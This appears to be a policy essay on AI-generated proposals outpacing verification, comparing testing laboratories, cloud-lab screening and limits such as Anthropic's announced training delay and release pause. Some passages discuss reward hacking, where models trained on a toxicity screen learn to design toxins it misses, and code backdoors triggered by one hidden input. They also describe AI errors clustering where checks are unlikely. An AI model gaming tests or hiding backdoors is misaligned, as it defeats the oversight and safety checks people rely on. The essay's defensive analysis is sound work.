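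This limit already exists for new chemicals sold in quantity in Europe, because an AI-designed solvent has to meet the same requirements as any other. Most AI-written code faces no equivalent limit. A government could write such a rule faster than the EU wrote REACH, but the history suggests that if a rule demands more testing than anyone can inspect, strict enforcement delays good products along with bad ones, and under lax enforcement companies learn that an incomplete file is enough.

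### Slowing AI development and release

A limit on the models themselves would affect every field at once. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which is meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment.

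Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model and covers only the training delay. If it is right, the postponement would be only about 5% as long as the six-week delay itself. That is plausible, since other companies keep training their models and Anthropic continues its own smaller-scale research.

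A delay of two or three days would barely reduce the number of proposals waiting for a check. If AI-generated proposals doubled every year, a three-day delay would leave about 0.6% fewer waiting at any given time, and halving the number would take a delay of a full year. The loss of good work would be equally small, because useful proposals would also arrive only a few days late.

The pause on releases has a more direct effect, because outsiders cannot act on the proposals of a model they cannot use. They can still use Anthropic's existing models or a competitor's, so some unchecked use will shift to those. Better misuse filters, the condition for ending the pause, should stop more people from getting help with an attack, but they will not keep an honest chemist from trusting a wrong answer.

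The 14-day wait comes closest to the rule that protected the users of the question-answering system, at least for proposals an AI system makes about changing the next AI system. Its developer can use such proposals almost immediately, and two weeks is long enough to run many software tests on a new model before relying on it for that work. But whether the wait reduces unchecked use depends on what Anthropic does during those days and what it would do if the results were bad. Even a thorough test of the model would not show that each of its later suggestions was right.

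Anthropic could start all three measures quickly because it needed nobody else's agreement. For the same reason, it can drop them just as quickly, and its competitors don't have to adopt them.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, *Claims Journal* reported. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

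The case is only weeks old and has produced no result. If the court granted the order, it would stop any of the five developers from gaining by continuing while the others stopped, a risk that is the main weakness of a voluntary delay. Developers outside the case could continue, and a California court would struggle to reach some of them, including the Chinese companies behind the best downloadable models. An order against further development would also leave today's models in use, and they already produce proposals faster than many laboratories and maintainers can check them.

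## Weighing checking capacity against limits as a differential-development bet

A new testing laboratory and a delay in training an AI model can both help testing grow faster relative to generation. Philosophers and policy researchers have argued since 2002 about when to deliberately change the relative speed of technologies, and their arguments are useful for judging where each policy is likely to work.

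### How the idea developed

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. If a technology could make a lot of money and needs no rare materials or large factories, Bostrom argued, somebody will probably develop it, and no ban will prevent every breach. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild, because one breach could be fatal. Governments can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order.

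Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an early example from ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught cities how to withstand sieges in order to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify the risky thing itself, like the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source, as a vaccine does. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels can for coal plants. A safety technology does little if the people it is meant to restrain can ignore it. The military resented the coded locks, for example, and may have set some of the codes to all zeros.

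Sandberg also worked on the most thorough academic treatment of the idea, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022). It sets out two requirements: people must be able to foresee what a technology will do, and they must be able to change when it arrives. It concludes that both are sometimes possible and offers the approach as one way to find policy options, which people should then weigh more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps both requirements.

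People can badly misjudge what research will lead to. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to shape surfaces that would not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it, and that American engineers then drew on it for the stealth bomber.

Well-informed people also disagree about which technologies are defensive, as *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) points out. A missile shield protects cities, but it may also make its owner more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen worries that funders who rely on the label "defensive" could create more problems than they solve, and he wants independent people from varied backgrounds to re-examine each case regularly.

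Testing is ambiguous in the same way. Equipment that measures whether a battery works as claimed is close to a safety technology, a category that Sandberg says includes trustworthy verification methods. A general-purpose robotic laboratory can take the same measurements, but it can also help people generate more proposals or produce substances that are too dangerous to make.

Bostrom calls a development neutral if it helps offense and defense equally. A laboratory could be neutral in this sense and still increase the danger. Suppose that, in the invented example, it raised both testing and generation by 20%, from 100 to 120 tests a month and from 1,000 to 1,200 proposals. The share tested would stay at 10%, but the number left untested would rise from 900 to 1,080.

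### The case for building

The best argument for checking capacity is that nobody needs permission to build it. Sandberg draws this conclusion from the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of many actors can do something harmful, the chance that at least one will do it by mistake grows with their number. The chance that at least one will do something beneficial grows in the same way. If ten countries each had a 30% chance of funding a good testing program, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 97%. A limit that works only if all ten join would have a 35% chance of success, even if each country were 90% likely to join.

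The comparison is slightly biased against limits, since one country's laboratories could not test everyone's proposals. But those laboratories would still do some good, whereas a treaty might do very little if one important country refused to join.

People who build checking capacity also don't need to know in advance which proposals are wrong. An X-ray beamline can measure a crystal even if no one suspects a problem, and it works equally well whether an AI or a person made the error.

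It is also easier to win political support for speeding something up than for slowing something down because, as Sandberg points out, researchers usually fight cuts to their field and welcome new money. AI companies, the White House and senators from both parties already back testing laboratories, though they probably disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Markets are unlikely to supply enough independent checking on their own. In its foreword to The Launch Sequence, a collection of project proposals, the Institute for Progress lists the automated replication of studies among the public goods that companies may neglect. Tomašev and colleagues likewise think research for the public good may go unfunded unless someone designs institutions to pay for it. The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues from an engineering principle, "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", that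 automated papers need automated verification.

Some kinds of checking fit the idea better than others. Sandberg borrows three conditions under which technology tends to solve a social problem: it acts directly on the cause, people can judge its success by uncontroversial criteria, and it improves on existing methods. Measuring whether a new alloy has the predicted strength meets all three, while testing whether an AI-written plan for a school system would help its pupils meets none very well.

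### When test results train the generators

AI developers use reinforcement learning to improve their models. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior behind the high scores more likely. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is therefore proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

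1. Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
2. Checking an answer takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The score closely follows the quality of the answer.
5. The score ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them.

If Wei is right, money spent on checking also partly supports generation. The Institute for Progress reasons similarly, treating easy verification as one sign of where AI will advance first.

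Most physical tests fit Wei's list poorly. The A-Lab attempted 58 targets in 17 days, or between three and four a day, whereas Wei's standard is a few seconds. He notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. This reply gets weaker as laboratories improve, because automation is meant to make tests faster, more numerous and less noisy. It hardly applies to software that checks proofs or code, which already has most of the five properties.

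A better generator is not necessarily more dangerous, since a smaller share of its proposals may be wrong. In the invented laboratory, 900 proposals a month initially go untested, and 95% of them, or 855, are false. Suppose the laboratory doubles its tests to 200, AI developers train on the results, and the number of proposals doubles to 2,000. Now 1,800 go untested. The false share would have to fall from 95% to about 47% to keep the number of untested false proposals at 855. It would have to fall further if people began to trust the improved system and used more of its proposals without waiting for tests.

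If the share of false proposals and people's habits stay the same, an extra test reduces the number of untested proposals only if it prompts, on average, less than one extra proposal.

Training on a test can also make the test less reliable, since AI agents can exploit its flaws much as they exploit a simulation's. If developers used a public laboratory's standard toxicity screen as a training signal, their models might learn to design toxic molecules that the screen misses. Passing the screen would then be weaker evidence of safety for everyone who relies on it.

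The obvious protection is to keep some tests out of training, much as examiners keep next year's questions secret. A laboratory could publish its ordinary data, then run a second kind of test on a random sample of the passes and release the details of that test later. This sacrifices a little openness and makes the results harder to reproduce, but that is a smaller loss than running the whole laboratory as a source of training data, which is the first purpose listed in the Cloud LAB Act.

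### Laboratories that can make dangerous things

A laboratory that tests a molecule for a distant customer may have to make it first, which worries people who study biological weapons. RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* summarizes an April 2025 paper that surveyed 15 cloud labs around the world and discussed how these labs could help someone develop or spread chemical or biological weapons.

The most uncomfortable evidence for advocates of public testing suggests that it could also help attackers. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center list experimental validation, equipment and trained staff among the physical barriers that still make biological attacks difficult, although they think these barriers are weakening. Someone with a list of AI-designed toxins doesn't know which of them work. Cheap, fast testing would let an attacker find out, just as it would let a drug company test its own designs.

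AI may lower the skill needed at the design stage too. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven AI agents and found that they could begin to operate specialist biological software. The paper calls for further tests of what the agents can design.

People disagree about how much danger this adds. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) judges that a cloud lab would in most cases help with only certain steps of a weapons program, but that the current limited screening might not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity. The think tank CNAS (2024) found that most cloud labs screen orders for malicious activity but some do not, and that experts differ widely on how likely a non-state group is to field a biological weapon. The forum post *No there are not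 hundreds of cloud labs in biology* warns that exaggerating the risk could alienate people whose help the field needs.

The number of laboratories matters because an attacker needs only one to accept, which is the unilateralist's curse in its original, harmful form. If an attacker applied to ten laboratories and each independently had a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 40%. Public funding could double the number of laboratories and raise that chance to 64%. If laboratories told one another about refused orders, the attacker would lose much of this advantage.

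On the other hand, a supervised laboratory can stop an attack by refusing an order, even from someone whom limits on generation cannot reach. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes that people can download, modify and run open models without any company watching. It recommends adaptive screening and monitoring at cloud labs and other points where a digital design could become biological material.

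The objection applies much more strongly to some facilities than to others. A laboratory that makes genetic material to order could greatly help a biological attacker, but an X-ray source that measures finished alloys, or a team that checks software, would usually be no help. A government could expand the safer kinds of checking first and open automated biology laboratories only as fast as it can supervise them.

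### Delay, blind spots and money that was coming anyway

Large facilities take years to build, while AI models change within months. If the length of tasks that AI agents can do keeps doubling every four to seven months, a facility that takes four years to build would open after seven to 12 doublings. By then, the proposals that need checking might not be the kind it was designed for.

Instruments become outdated more slowly than models, though, because a microscope can examine a crystal whichever AI system proposed it. Funding for operators or extra hours on existing machines can also take effect within months. Sandbrink and colleagues' requirement that someone be able to change the timing is therefore much easier to meet by paying for staff and machine time than by paying for new buildings.

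It is also possible to spend too early. The Institute for Progress gives the example of formally verifying all the software in critical infrastructure, which would have been enormously expensive with the tools available when it wrote. Better AI could suddenly make this affordable, so governments might do better to track the cost and fix their slow procurement rules first. For laboratory tests, an equivalent would be a standby contract, under which a laboratory agrees on prices and methods now and the government buys tests when it needs them.

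A harder problem is that tests detect only the hazards they are designed to detect. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, looked safe because they were not very poisonous and did not burn. Nobody had tested what they would do to the ozone layer. AI-designed organisms could cause a similar problem, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of known hazards are not enough when people can design new hazards fairly easily.

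Deliberate deception makes this worse, because a deceiver needs only one case that the checker missed. A program might work perfectly unless it receives one particular 64-bit number, which opens a backdoor. Trying every number at a million a second would take almost 600,000 years, so more ordinary tests would be close to useless. An inspector reading the code might find the backdoor in an afternoon, and a formal proof could rule one out. Part of any testing budget should therefore pay people to look for harms that are not on the list and to keep watching products after they go on sale, although some unforeseen harms will still get through.

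The last objection is that extra funding for safety may change little. Governments want automated laboratories for economic growth and competition with China, so many will be built regardless of concern about AI safety. The Institute for Progress estimated worldwide funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment at roughly $100 million a year. NSF's 20 cloud laboratories alone will receive $380 million over four years, or about $95 million a year. If a safety-minded donor added $5 million a year, the network's annual budget would rise by about 5%, and most of the extra laboratory time would probably go to discovery rather than checking. NSF might also cut its own spending in response. If it cut 60 cents for every dollar donated, the $5 million would add only $2 million of laboratory time.

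This is a strong argument against using safety money to buy general capacity. It is much weaker against paying for checks that growth-minded funders neglect, such as repeating someone else's test or examining a product already on sale. Sandberg suggests that unglamorous work is often a good candidate for this kind of funding, and confirming a competitor's result fits that description.

### The case for limits

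Limits should take priority over tests when the danger is that a proposal works. Testing protects people from wrong answers, but if someone asks an AI system for a more contagious virus, the danger is a correct answer, which could be catastrophic, so checking it would only help the attacker. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was keeping protein design and other biology research capabilities out of general access in its most capable model. No amount of laboratory testing could replace that restriction. The Institute for Progress, which generally prefers building defenses, also thinks that parts of biosecurity need controls on who gets the technology, because the worst pandemics would spread faster than defenses could be deployed.

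Limits should prevent more ordinary mistakes than extra testing does, unless the testing halves the rate at which people skip the check. Limits also reduce harms that nobody has thought to test for, because some products that would have caused them are never made. A company can put a limit in place in a day.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans. Nielsen writes that a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, even though it never produced a general ban. Sandberg's survey of past restrictions includes other successes. In 1995, for example, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them on the battlefield, and interest in such weapons has stayed low.

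Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. Whether a limit meets these conditions depends heavily on where it falls, as three possible limits illustrate.

| | Training a leading AI model | Using a downloaded model | Selling an AI-designed chemical in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, visible facilities | Yes | No | Often |
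| Few people want it | No | No | No |
| One body decides and enforces | No | No | Largely |

A limit on what people generate with models they already have would meet none of the conditions. Inspectors could at least check data centers to enforce a limit on training, and a rule at the point of sale involves a seller and a regulator.

### What limits cost

The oldest objection to limits is that people evade them. In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading, but code was too easy to copy and send abroad. When it restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research, private funders continued and some states paid for the work themselves. Sandberg concludes that bans affect legitimate research and business more than the underlying technology. Bans on recreational drugs sharply reduced scientific study of them, while criminals kept inventing new compounds.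 A cap on AI-generated molecules could similarly restrain university chemists, who would have tested the molecules, without stopping people who would use them untested.

Limits also delay beneficial technologies. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate by the global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen that a set of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, could save about 3.6 million lives a year. Delaying all of them by one day would mean nearly 10,000 more deaths. The foreword criticizes the original idea of differential development for neglecting such losses.

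A limit on generating proposals delays a vaccine only if a shortage of new proposals is holding it up. If ten good candidates are already in line for trials that can test only two at a time, losing the weakest three changes nothing for several years. So a limit does the least harm in fields with the longest testing queues. A limit on training AI models is less selective, because it might also hold back a system that could shorten the trials or find a much better candidate.

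Competition between countries hinders limits more than it hinders laboratories. Bostrom asked what a majority of countries would gain by banning a dangerous machine if less scrupulous ones carried on. In a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, Sandbrink and colleagues similarly write that delay may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating ones lead the technology. That condition sometimes holds for a while. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks others might need more than a decade to catch up.

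A temporary lead is useful only if somebody uses the time. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) complains that with export controls, too often "buying time becomes an end unto itself". According to the post *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, slowing a technology can mean that something protective arrives first, that change comes in smaller steps, or only that everything happens later. If a company postpones a model by six weeks and no laboratory does anything different in that time, the order of events stays the same.

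In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress responded in August with a more precise version, in which the government would define in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have reasons to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI capabilities.

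Safety research and wider use of existing AI would have opposite effects on checking. Safety research could include better ways to test proposals. Wider use would probably produce many more proposals, because more people would have more computing power to run the models. A government policy that slows the most advanced research could therefore also lengthen the testing queue.

### A rule that needs a laboratory

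Although the two policies seem to compete for the same political attention, there is a good argument that each makes the other work better, at least when the limit is a rule against unchecked use. People cannot obey such a rule if there is nowhere to get a test, and they will try hard to get around it if getting a test takes nine years, as it would for a proposal at the back of the hypothetical laboratory's queue after its first year.

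The rule would need far less capacity than that queue suggests, because it applies only to proposals that someone wants to use. In the example, that is about 20 of the 1,000 proposals a month. A laboratory could set aside a separate line for them.

The line would need some slack. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals, random test times and one test at a time, the average time from request to result is

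1 ÷ (tests the line can do in a month − requests a month).

With 20 requests a month and room for 25 tests, the average wait is a fifth of a month, or about six days. With room for 21, it is a whole month, and with room for 40, it is a day and a half. The line with room for 25 keeps the wait short because it is idle a fifth of the time, so a funder who insists on keeping every machine busy would make the rule much harder to tolerate. The formula suits short tests, and a month-long experiment would still take at least a month.

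If the two policies are complements, they should achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. The example starts with 18 unchecked uses a month, and doubling the tests lowers them to 16. Suppose that a rule without a fast line would lower them from 18 to nine, because half of the companies would ignore it, and that a rule with a fast line would lower them to two. The combination would prevent 16 unchecked uses a month, while the separate effects add up to 11. The compliance rates are guesses, and nobody has measured them in an experiment.

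Past cases partly support the argument. Many files under the EU's chemicals law were incomplete, and auditors in Gujarat often gave factories the readings they wanted until the rules for hiring and paying auditors changed. Having rules and laboratories is not enough if customers can choose a lenient checker.

Treating checking capacity and limits as complements also has a political weakness. A legislature can fund laboratories, which bring jobs and good publicity, without passing a testing rule, which brings complaints from companies. One way to prevent this is to pass both at once and have the rule take effect when the average wait for a test has stayed below, say, 30 days for six months. Opponents would then have a reason to keep the queue long, so the law would also need a fixed date after which the rule applies regardless of the wait.

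The link between laboratories and slower AI development is weaker. A pause could give testers time to catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay is long enough to train some reviewers or sign a contract, but far too short to build anything.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three abilities a society needs to develop AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to build and use more capable systems without disaster. Risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the danger is too great. A laboratory that catches a faulty design contributes to safety progress, because people can then benefit from an AI system they don't fully trust. A rule against unchecked use is a mild form of restraint, because it limits how people use AI but not the models themselves.

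Checking capacity's contribution to risk evaluation is the easiest to overlook. A failed test gives information about one molecule, but a record of thousands of tests shows how often each AI system is wrong, in which fields, and whether its errors cluster where the information available to it suggested that no one would check. That record could be used to set the thresholds that a policy of pacing needs.

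Even a modest random sample would be useful. A regulator might require a review of an AI system when 16 or more of 200 randomly chosen proposals are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the regulator would order an unnecessary review a little less than one time in 20. If it were 10%, the regulator would miss the problem about one time in seven. A larger sample would make both mistakes less likely. These figures depend on random sampling, so a laboratory that tests only what customers send in could not produce them.

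### Terms that would favor safety

The objections to checking capacity mostly concern how a laboratory runs, so a funder can address many of them in the terms of a grant. The first term would reserve a share of time for independent checks and allow some of it to go unused. The cost depends almost entirely on the kind of test. A line with room for 25 tests a month can do 300 a year, which would cost roughly $40,000 at CACHE's price of about $133 a molecule and about $16 million at the cancer-biology project's cost of $53,000 an experiment.

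Payment should go through a fund that the customer does not control. A company that wants to use an AI-designed component could pay a standard fee into the fund, which would randomly assign a laboratory able to do the test. The company would learn the result at the same time as whoever enforces the rule. This would copy the main features of the successful experiment in Gujarat, including having other people repeat the measurements on a random sample. The fee would have to be low for small companies and academics, who would otherwise be most tempted to skip the test.

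Requests need screening before any robot starts work. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that filters on what people ask for are badly suited to biology, because nobody can reliably predict from a design what it will do. They propose a three-tier system for checking who is asking, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Companies that make DNA to order can see both the sequence and the customer. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* recommends that they screen both and report suspicious customers to the police.

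A public laboratory could do the same and also compare requests over time, since an attacker may split one alarming experiment into ten that look harmless. Brockmann and colleagues warn about customers who conceal their identity, so an email address and a credit card should probably not be enough as identification. Screening will slow some honest requests and turn away a few. To keep the line fast, the laboratory could approve regular users once and then check only what has changed.

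Priority should depend on how much harm a test is likely to prevent for its cost. If a test would catch any error, the expected benefit per dollar is

(chance of use without a test × chance that the proposal is wrong × damage if it is) ÷ cost of the test.

Three invented cases show how the ranking might come out.

| | Battery additive nobody has adopted | Additive for drinking-water pipes | Patch for hospital software |
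|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of use without a test | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that it is wrong | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Damage if wrong | $5 million | $50 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $30,000 | $3 million | $160,000 |
| Cost of the test | $10,000 | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| Harm prevented per dollar | $3 | $15 | $40 |

The battery additive is the most likely to be wrong and the least urgent to test. The patch comes first because the hospital is about to install it and the test is cheap, even though the pipe additive could do far more damage. But with only $200,000 to spend and no other patches waiting, the laboratory should test the pipe additive, because that test prevents the most harm. The laboratory would have to estimate these numbers, and companies would have a reason to understate the chance that they will go ahead without testing. Requiring companies to register AI-designed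 components before using them would give the laboratory better information than asking them would.

A ranking like this leaves out harms that nobody has quantified. The funder could set aside perhaps a tenth of the reserved time for people who want to look for unexpected effects in products that have already passed, and pay them more when they find one. Some of those tests should stay out of data AI developers can train on.

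The funder should expect to be wrong about some of this. Nielsen advises regular re-evaluation, which is easy for a laboratory because its records can show what its results changed. Every two years, outsiders could count how many proposals people stopped using or corrected after a failed test, how many new proposals grew out of the laboratory's data, and how many suspicious requests it refused. If the laboratory had prompted thousands of new proposals but stopped hardly any bad ones, it might still deserve funding as a science project, but the funder should stop paying for it from the safety budget.
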